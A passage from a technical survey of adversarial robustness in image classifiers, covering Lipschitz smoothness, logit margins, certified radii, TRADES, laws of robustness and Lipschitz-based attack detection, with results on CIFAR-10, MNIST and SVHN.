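Cisse and colleagues justify this by showing that an attack with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most λΛε, where Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant and λ is the loss function's. For cross-entropy and the ℓ∞ norm, λ is at most 2. With a budget of 8/255, the loss can therefore rise by at most 0.06 if Λ = 1, which is very little. If Λ = 100, the limit is 6.3, which is too large to guarantee useful protection. Parseval networks matched the best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and were more robust than ordinary networks. Adding adversarial examples to the training data made them more robust still.

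Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the difference between a network's logits on a clean image and on its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. A few months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way and cut its accuracy to 0.6%.

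Logit pairing compares the logits at only one adversarial point per image, so the penalty can fall either because the network has become smoother or because the training attack has become worse at finding the points where the logits change most. The smoothness term in TRADES also depends on a single adversarial point, though networks trained with TRADES have been much more robust under AutoAttack.

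### A smooth and robust classifier exists

If two classes contained nearly identical images, a classifier could tell them apart only by changing its output quickly, so smoothness would reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues looked for such images in four datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Usual attack budget |
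|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three bad examples out of 73,257, including a duplicated image with two different labels. The Restricted ImageNet figure also excludes a handful. On the 0–255 scale, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 in some colour value, but the attacker can change each value by only 8.

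Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. If two inputs from different classes were closer than that, an attacker who could move each by r could bring them to the same point, and no classifier could label both correctly. For the CIFAR-10 images, r is 0.106, more than three times the distance an attacker is usually allowed to move an input.

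They then prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. For each class i, let X_i be the set of all possible inputs of that class, and let

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the lowest value. The proof takes three steps.

1. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any set by at most s. Each f_i therefore changes by at most s/r, so f is 1/r-Lipschitz.
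2. An input of class y has f_y = 0, because it belongs to X_y. Every other class has a value of at least 2, because its inputs are at least 2r away.
3. After a move of size r, f_y is at most 1 and the other values are at least 1. The true class therefore still has the lowest value, with a tie possible only at exactly r.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with the only cat at 0 and the only dog at 1, so that r is 0.5. At the cat, the values are 0 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". If an attacker moves the input to 0.3, the values become 0.6 and 1.4, and the answer is still "cat". The values are equal when the input is at 0.5, halfway between the two animals.

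Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from the training methods and isn't inherent in the images. They also checked that standard architectures can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, by training networks with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on clean images and 99.99% under attack. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair test of learning, but it shows that suitable weights exist.

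### How smooth are trained networks?

To compare training methods, Yang and colleagues looked at how much a network's output changes relative to its input. They summed the output change over the classes, measured the input change in the ℓ∞ norm, and searched within the attack budget around each test image for the largest ratio of the two. The search used a procedure like PGD, so the true maximum may be higher. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in per cent. Each gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

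| Training method | Lipschitz constant | Clean | PGD-10 | Clean gap | PGD-10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.7 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| AT | 26.2 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
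| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 14.79 | 36.26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

The local linearity penalty discourages the loss from curving near each image. The tested version of robust self-training adds λ times the adversarial loss to the clean loss. In TRADES, β weights the smoothness term.

Smoother networks are generally more robust, and raising β usually makes TRADES networks both smoother and more robust. But a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant is not always the more robust one. The network with the input-gradient penalty is about as smooth as the TRADES network with β = 1, yet its accuracy under attack is less than half as high. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a much larger constant than the gradient penalty (2,145 against 887) but higher accuracy under attack (79.9% against 62.1%). On MNIST with a small network,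 raising β from 3 to 6 lowers the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack also falls, from 96.7% to 93.7%.

Part of the reason may be the scale of the outputs, which affects the constant but not the predictions. Yang and colleagues didn't adjust for scale.

The AT network seems to have a different problem, which is that its robustness generalises poorly. It resisted the attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Yang and colleagues say that the two penalty methods generalise much better. This seems generous, since the network trained with the gradient penalty resisted the attack on only about 25% of its training images, so its robustness could not fall much on test images.

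They also tried dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off randomly chosen units during training. Adding dropout to TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%, lowered the Lipschitz constant from 13.1 to 8.1 and cut the robust gap from 42.65 to 26.49 points. On SVHN, dropout made AT, robust self-training and TRADES all smoother and more robust.

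The paper's discussion says that dropout makes every method smoother, but in its CIFAR-10 results dropout raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 for AT and from 23.8 to 34.5 for robust self-training with λ = 2. Accuracy under attack fell slightly in both cases, even though the robust gap narrowed. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

### What the existence theorem leaves open

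A classifier that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no attack can change its prediction. But it classifies only one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly. Smoothness is useful only if the true class's score also stays well above the others, and the existence proof depends on both the gap of 2 between values and the slope of 1/r.

Separation is also an easy condition for a set of images to meet. In the ℓ∞ norm, two CIFAR-10 images are far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot, which is true of almost any two photographs. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after assigning the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The closest images with different labels were 0.125 apart within the training set and 0.098 apart between the test and training sets. The real classes are further apart, but both distances are more than twice the attack budget. The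 same construction would therefore give a perfectly robust classifier for meaningless labels, even though no training method could learn to predict those labels on new images.

The theorem also concerns every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs may exist, but argue that they must be rare because the test sets don't contain any. Given this, it is reasonable to expect that high accuracy on these test sets is possible. But this argument doesn't help us build the classifier, because f depends on the distance to the set of all possible cats. If we use the cats in the training set instead, we get an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image.

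Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, question the assumption that an image's true label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. They reproduce MNIST and CIFAR-10 images whose true class changes after a small perturbation, and argue that a classifier should not be penalised for changing its answer too. They also prove that, under the usual definition of an attack, robustness need not reduce accuracy if the best possible classifier never changes its answer within the budget. However, their ℓ2 example uses a perturbation of size 6. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 1.7, so their objection probably matters little at that budget.

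### How much data does a robust classifier need?

Even when the classes are separated, training may not find the smooth classifier. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a family of problems in which a robust classifier exists but is almost impossible to learn, even though an accurate one is easy to learn.

Each input in these problems is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary fixed rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A learner that uses only the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change. A robust learner has to rely on the rule, and it can only guess the label of a combination that wasn't in its training data.

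With 23 numbers per input, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy averaged over all possible rules can't exceed 50.6%. Yet inputs with different labels always differ by at least 2 in one of the first 22 numbers. This makes the problem r-separated with r = 1, so Yang and colleagues' smooth classifier exists for it.

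Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust in the ℓ∞ norm, a robust classifier can always be learned from enough data. But for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, if a classifier robust to 16/255 exists, the number of examples that guarantees 99% robust accuracy at 8/255 has about 3,700 digits. This is what the nearest-neighbour method needs in the worst case, and real images are presumably much easier.

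CIFAR-10 seems to share some features of the constructed problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the top 512 components left about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained reached about 85% test accuracy. The top 16 components held about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only about 43%. Much of the information that generalises therefore lies in directions where a small perturbation can erase it.

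Prach and Lampert ran most of their robustness experiments on networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes them smooth by design. They report certified robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network's scores prove that no attack within the budget can succeed. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points, even with total computation held fixed. Extra computation without more data helped less, and its benefit levelled off.

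The networks had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly. One of them had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that steep slopes are the whole problem, because these networks can't have steep slopes. They lack a large enough gap between the scores on new images, and more data seems to be the most reliable way to get it. DyART's large gain from extra generated images is consistent with this.

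### How large does a smooth network need to be?

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that smoothness also has a price in network size, a result they called the universal law of robustness. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives its current form. Take n training examples of d numbers each, with some noise in the labels, and a model with p parameters that fits them so closely that its error is below the noise level by an amount η. Up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

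η √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples without requiring smoothness takes roughly n parameters. At p = n, the square root is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Reducing it to 1 takes p = nd, or about 154 million parameters for 50,000 images of 3,072 values each.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its average by only about L/√d, so its chance of fitting n examples with random label noise is small, roughly e^(−ndη²/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about ndη²/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

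How far the law applies to image classifiers is unclear. It concerns models that fit noise, but standard image datasets have few wrong labels. The relevant d may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values, because natural images fill only a small part of the space. In general, the law requires weights of limited size, since Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds without this limit for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor. A smooth fit with such a network therefore takes roughly one neuron per training example.

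Peter relaxes isoperimetry to cover data with heavier tails. The law keeps its strength only if the parameter count, including a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that, the guaranteed minimum falls faster as the model grows, and reaches 1 at around n√d parameters instead of nd. Size doesn't guarantee smoothness either, since Peter cites a proof by Bombari and colleagues that random features, a simple type of model, stay non-robust however large they are.

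The law also leaves open whether a network that resists attacks on its training images will resist them on new ones, which Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic" open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two questions for arbitrary data. Wu, Huang and Zhang had derived a minimum Lipschitz constant that grows as n^(1/d) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), and *Does Order Matter* shows that it grows at the same rate for robust losses. For CIFAR-10, however, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound hardly changes with the amount of data and can't explain why more data helps so much.

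All these results limit a slope, which depends on the scale of the scores, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels can't keep this distance large unless it has about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated distance grew with network width, then levelled off. Their fully connected CIFAR-10 networks were only about 50% accurate on clean test images, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for more accurate networks. To extend the proof to networks whose weights vary continuously, they had to divide the average score gap by the Lipschitz constant, which reintroduces the slope.

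## How do margin and smoothness together guarantee robustness?

Dividing the logit margin by the slope of the logits gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. This distance can be small despite a large margin if the logits change quickly, or despite a gentle slope if the top two logits are nearly tied.

### The bound and its proof

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves this in a form that needs only a local slope. Take an image x with true class y and a positive logit margin γ. For every other class j, call the difference z_y − z_j the true class's lead over j. Suppose that within distance r of x, no lead differs from its value at x by more than L times the distance moved. Then the prediction can't change under any perturbation δ with

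‖δ‖ < min(r, γ/L)

The proof takes three steps.

1. At x, every lead is at least γ, because γ is the smallest of them.
2. Since δ is shorter than r, it can reduce each lead by at most L‖δ‖.
3. Since δ is also shorter than γ/L, that reduction is less than γ. Every lead stays positive, so y still has the highest logit.

The distance min(r, γ/L) is the image's certified radius. If r is at least 1, a network with γ = 4 and L = 8 has a certified radius of 0.5, and one with γ = 2 and L = 2 has a certified radius of 1. The second network's certified radius is twice as large even though its logit margin is half as large. For a linear classifier with two classes, γ/L is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so increasing it makes the classifier itself more robust as well as improving the guarantee. Even if the smoothness term in TRADES reduces the margin, as Kim and colleagues argue, it could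 still make a network more robust by reducing the slope by a larger factor.

As with the linear classifier, multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged. For the first network it becomes 40/80, which is still 0.5. Liu and Chan's effective margin is also unchanged by this scaling, but it uses only the slope at the image, so it estimates the distance without guaranteeing it.

Here L bounds the slope of a lead, which is the difference between two logits. If we know only that each logit has a slope of at most L, the guarantee drops to γ/(2L), because one logit could rise while the other falls. This version gives exactly r for the classifier that Yang and colleagues built for r-separated data, where γ is 2 and L is 1/r. If L instead bounds the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole logit vector per unit of input change, the guarantee is γ/(√2L).

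### An older version of the same idea

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, found the link between margin and slope nine years before Szegedy and colleagues' work on adversarial examples. They wanted to extend the SVM to data where only distances are known, such as strings of text compared by the number of edits between them. They considered functions f that are at least 1 on every positive training point and at most −1 on every negative one, and chose the f with the smallest Lipschitz constant L as their classifier.

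f is 0 on the decision boundary, so it changes by at least 1 between any training point and the boundary. Every training point is therefore at least 1/L from the boundary. Since the required change is fixed, making f as smooth as possible makes this guaranteed distance as large as possible. With a cat at 0 and a dog at 1, f has to change by at least 2 over a distance of 1. The smallest possible L is 2, which guarantees a distance of 0.5 and puts the boundary halfway between the animals.

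If f must be linear, this method gives the SVM. If f can be any Lipschitz function, the nearest-neighbour classifier is one solution. Von Luxburg and Bousquet suggested restricting the choice of functions to avoid overfitting, since the distance of 1/L to the boundary applies only to training points. For a new image, f might be close to 0 and the boundary much nearer.

### How loose is the guarantee?

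The bound is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so an attack larger than the certified radius may still fail. The calculation assumes that the lead could fall at the steepest permitted rate all the way to the boundary, and a real network may have no direction in which that happens.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees tailored to individual images. They take L to be the steepest slope of any lead within a radius R, and choose the R that gives the best guarantee. A larger R allows for longer perturbations but may include steeper regions. Suppose a lead stays at 4 up to a distance of 0.9 from the image, then falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 1, a slope of 40. With R = 0.9 the certified radius is 0.9, but with any larger R it is 4/40 = 0.1.

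A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, so it also certifies only 0.1 in this example. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would look much like this, nearly constant within each class and steep in between. A global constant would then describe only the steep parts, where there are few images.

They compared the two kinds of guarantee on networks with one hidden layer. On average, the global guarantee was 69% of the local one for an MNIST network without regularisation, 22% for the equivalent CIFAR-10 network, and 13% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. However, the computation needed for their own local guarantee grows rapidly with each added layer.

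Computing even the exact global constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured how much this shrinks the guarantee for a small convolutional network on 28-by-28-pixel images. The table shows the factor for each simplification, and the last column is for a network trained with their method.

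| Simplification | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants in place of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant in place of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant in place of the shortest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 82. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had size 0.97. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layers' constants. The product is exact only if the change that each layer stretches most is also the change that the next layer stretches most.

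The split between the first two rows is approximate, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the global and local constants from the steepest gradients they could find. Still, it suggests that part of the gap Hein and Andriushchenko attributed to using a global constant may come from multiplying constants across layers, since their global constant was also such a product.

### Lipschitz-margin training

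The last column of the table shows that training can make the guarantee much tighter. In Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), the user chooses a target radius c. At each training step, the method computes an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant and adds √2·c·L to every logit except the true class's before computing the ordinary loss. The true class then has the highest logit only if its original logit margin is large enough to certify the radius c.

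Suppose the target is 0.5 and L is 2, so the added amount is 1.41. The cat photograph's logits change from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 2.41, 1.41), and its cross-entropy rises from 0.41 to 1.12. The network can't meet the target by multiplying its logits by 10, because that also multiplies L by 10. The actual logit margin becomes 10, but the required margin becomes 14.1. At least until an image reaches its target radius, this blocks the shortcut that Liu and Chan blame for short distances, in which the logits grow but the boundary doesn't move. If c is too large, though, the best solution is a constant function, whose output no attack can change because it ignores the image.

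LMT raised the median certified ℓ2 radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The typical guarantee was thus slightly larger than the typical successful attack on the ordinary network. An ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036, because changing all 784 pixels by s gives an ℓ2 change of 28s. A much slower method by Kolter and Wong had guaranteed an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images with the same architecture.

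Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained larger networks on SVHN and attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small ℓ2 perturbations. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each perturbation size.

| Perturbation size (ℓ2) | LMT | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
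| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation both limit how much the weight matrices can stretch their inputs, but here they were no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer two reasons. These methods don't encourage a larger logit margin, and they don't account for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs and can undo the limit on the weights. LMT addresses both problems, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The certified radii on SVHN were also small, with a median of about 0.03, so the bound doesn't guarantee most of the improvement under attack.

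### 1-Lipschitz networks

LMT lets the slope vary and measures it during training, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network, the kind Prach and Lampert mostly used, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design. The network certifies an image at an ℓ2 budget of ε if it classifies the image correctly with a logit margin above √2·ε. For the common budget of 36/255, the logit margin must exceed 0.20. With the slope fixed, training can improve only the margin. Von Luxburg and Bousquet's method instead fixes the gap and reduces the slope.

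Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their tutorial on a decade of this work, that the guarantee requires only one pass through the network. Prach and Lampert say that randomised smoothing, a rival method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, usually needs several thousand passes.

Any Lipschitz classifier can be divided by its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions, so fixing the slope at 1 restricts the network's decisions less than it might seem. But the scale of the logits matters during training because the cross-entropy depends on it. If we multiply the logits by s before computing the loss in a two-class problem, an image's influence on the weight update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(sγ)). The table gives this quantity for two images, one just on the right side of the boundary and one just on the wrong side.

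| Scale s | Correct image, γ = 0.2 | Misclassified image, γ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

With a small s, training keeps increasing the margins of images that the network already classifies correctly, which favours robustness, while a large s favours accuracy by focusing training almost entirely on misclassified images. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) uses the parameters of the loss to control this trade-off, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does the same for networks that label every pixel. *LiST* points out that changing the scale s is equivalent to changing the permitted Lipschitz constant, and argues that a strict limit of 1 often prevents networks from producing the large margins needed for certification.

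1-Lipschitz networks are still much less accurate than ordinary networks. In *LipNeXt*'s (2026) comparison, an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 136 million parameters classifies 71.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 64.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* scales such networks up to a billion parameters and improves on almost all earlier results, but not on the 49.0% at 108/255. These numbers aren't comparable with AutoAttack results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

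### Rewarding margin and smoothness together

Khazem's training method, MaCS, adds a term for each half of the ratio to the ordinary loss:

cross-entropy + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − γ)² + 0.5 · KL(p‖p̃)

The second term penalises logit margins below 1. The third is a KL divergence like the one in TRADES, except that p̃ is the prediction on a copy of the image with random noise and blur, not on an adversarial example.

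On CIFAR-100, Khazem reports that MaCS raised the average logit margin of one network from 2.31 to 3.64 and cut its sensitivity from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03. This ratio isn't a certified radius, because sensitivity here means the average change in the logits under random noise, relative to the size of the noise. An attacker looks for the worst direction, which can be far steeper than a random one. The paper also gives the same two margins for a different architecture, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

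Khazem tested robustness on common corruptions such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. For one architecture, average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 46.1% to 51.2%. Some of these corruptions resemble the noise and blur used in training. For another architecture, Khazem reports separate results for the corruptions that don't, and the gains were 0.8 percentage points for weather effects and 1.3 for digital distortions. Khazem didn't test worst-case attacks and says that MaCS provides no certified robustness.

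Khazem also concedes that a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant. Pinsker's inequality limits the total change in the probabilities to √(2·KL). When the attack in the earlier example changed the prediction from cat to dog, the divergence was 0.24, so the total change could be at most 0.69, and it was 0.67. But the inequality doesn't limit the change in the logits. If the logits go from (20, 10, 0) to (15, 10, 0), the divergence is only about 0.006, even though the true class's lead has halved.

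MaCS shows that a network can gain margin and smoothness at the same time when the loss rewards both. It doesn't show what the KL term alone does to the margin. Khazem trained a network with only the KL term added, but reports its accuracy and the quality of its probabilities, not its margins.

### Using the bound to detect attacks

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply the bound in reverse. Suppose an attack within the budget ε turns an image with logit margin γ into one that the network assigns to a wrong class with margin γ′. The true class's lead over that class has gone from at least γ to −γ′ or lower. This is a change of at least γ + γ′, and it can't exceed Lε, so

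γ′ ≤ Lε − γ

The defender doesn't know γ, but γ can't be negative if the network classified the original image correctly. A detector that rejects every input whose top logit leads by Lε or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 2 and ε = 0.5, it rejects any input with a lead of 1 or less. It also rejects clean images with leads that small.

On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, this detector caught every successful attack, as the bound guarantees. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues report that rejecting inputs with a certified radius below ε excludes many more clean images, 22% at 0.1 and 86% at 0.5. This is puzzling because the two rules appear to be equivalent.

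For ordinary networks, which have no useful global constant, they estimate L from the input and a perturbed copy of it. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting detectors caught every attack in the main test, but false alarms rose from about 15% at a budget of 0.05 to about 93% at 0.5. The formal guarantee held for 62% to 83% of the successful attacks. It requires a high enough estimate of L, but a defender can't check this without the original clean image and therefore can't tell which inputs the guarantee covers.

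Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that tries to maximise the wrong class's lead. The detectors still caught every such attack on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covered only 3% to 31% of them. A more thorough search for steep slopes raised this to between 67.5% and 99.5%, but caused a few more false alarms. The method did much worse in the ℓ∞ norm. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, the detector they tested rejected 90.5% of clean images.

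Adversarial training made the detectors more practical. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one detector's false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, while it still caught more than 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues credit larger margins, but the detector compares the margin with the slope, so a gentler slope would also reduce false alarms. The gentler slope may well be the main reason, since adversarial training reduced the average local Lipschitz constant from 426 to 26 in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements.

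## What does the TRADES smoothness term do, and why was it expected to enlarge the margin?

TRADES trains a network on the ordinary loss for clean images plus β times a measure of how much an attack can change the network's output. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and derived it from a theorem about two-class problems. The smoothness term in that theorem rewards a large margin, but most people now train with a different formula for the term, which does not reward a large margin.

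### Two parts of the robust error

The derivation starts by splitting a classifier's mistakes into two groups. The natural error is the share of inputs that it misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can flip them. Together they make up the robust error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

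This holds exactly for every classifier, because an input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or flipped by the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 47.0% under PGD-20, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 40.3%. A TRADES network with the same architecture and β = 6 had a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of at least 28.3%. It made slightly more mistakes on clean images, but attacks could flip far fewer of its correct answers.

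Zhang and colleagues use a toy distribution to show how sharply the two errors can conflict. The inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive over consecutive intervals of width ε.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (follows the stripes) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

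The most accurate classifier labels every clean input correctly, but every input is within ε of a decision boundary, so an attacker can change all of its predictions. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack.

The classes touch in this example, but Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are almost seven times the attack budget apart. The example therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must conflict for photographs.

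### The upper bound

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because both count mistakes and a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. The standard remedy is to minimise a smoother surrogate loss φ instead. With two classes, the network gives each input x a single score f(x), and the label y is +1 or −1. The answer is right when α = f(x)y is positive, and φ(α) falls as α grows. Examples are the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0), which SVMs use, and the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^(−α)), which is the two-class cross-entropy in base 2.

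Zhang and colleagues require φ to be classification-calibrated. This means that if one label is more likely than the other for some input, a score with the wrong sign always costs more on average than the best score. Their Theorem 3.1 then says that, for any distribution, any score function f and any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R\*_φ) + E max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)

Here R_rob is the robust error and R\*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier can achieve. R_φ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs and R\*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ depends on φ, converts excess loss into excess error, and is the identity for the hinge loss. The last term takes the worst x′ within ε of each x and averages over the inputs.

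The proof takes three steps.

1. Replace the robust error by the sum of the natural and boundary errors.
2. Apply an older theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which says that the natural error exceeds its optimum by at most ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R\*_φ).
3. If an input is within ε of the boundary, some x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′)/λ is negative or zero. φ is then at least 1, so its average is at least the boundary error.

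The third step also counts inputs that are near the boundary but already misclassified, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

### What the lower bound shows

Theorem 3.2 shows that the upper bound is tight in the worst case. For any excess robust error between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal, so no smaller bound of this kind can hold for every distribution and classifier.

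The proof uses a classifier that gives every input a negative score, although the positive label is at least as likely everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all its error is natural error. The λ used in the proof is so small that the smoothness term almost vanishes. The theorem thus shows that the older bound on natural error is tight, but it doesn't show that the smoothness term is close to the boundary error of any classifier that has a boundary.

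Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the bound on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s. The differences were about 0.006, which they describe as very small. The robust error was also only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

### The algorithm

The theorem suggests minimising the sum of the two surrogate terms. Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and use λ to set the balance between accuracy and robustness. For more than two classes, they replace φ by a multi-class loss L such as cross-entropy:

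L(p, y) + β · max L(p, p′), with β = 1/λ

where p is the prediction on the clean image and p′ is the prediction on a perturbed one. They present this step as a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't cover it. It also changes the role of λ, which rescales the scores inside φ in the theorem but weights the whole term here.

For each batch of images, training goes as follows.

1. Add a very small amount of random noise to each clean image. At the clean image itself the gradient of the smoothness term is zero, so PGD would have no direction to move in.
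2. Run PGD to increase L(p, p′). On CIFAR-10 this takes 10 steps of size 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.
3. Adjust the weights to lower L(p, y) + β · L(p, p\*), where p\* is the prediction on the image that PGD found.

In TRADES, the label appears only in the loss on the clean image. The attack in AT is designed to move the prediction away from the true label, while the attack in TRADES is designed to move it away from the network's prediction on the clean image. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes this clean prediction as a soft label for the attacked image. If the network gives a clean cat photograph a 66% chance of being a cat, the smoothness term penalises any departure from 66% on the attacked version. Unlabelled images can also contribute to this term.

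### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with PGD-20. The table gives the results for five of these values, in per cent. The boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
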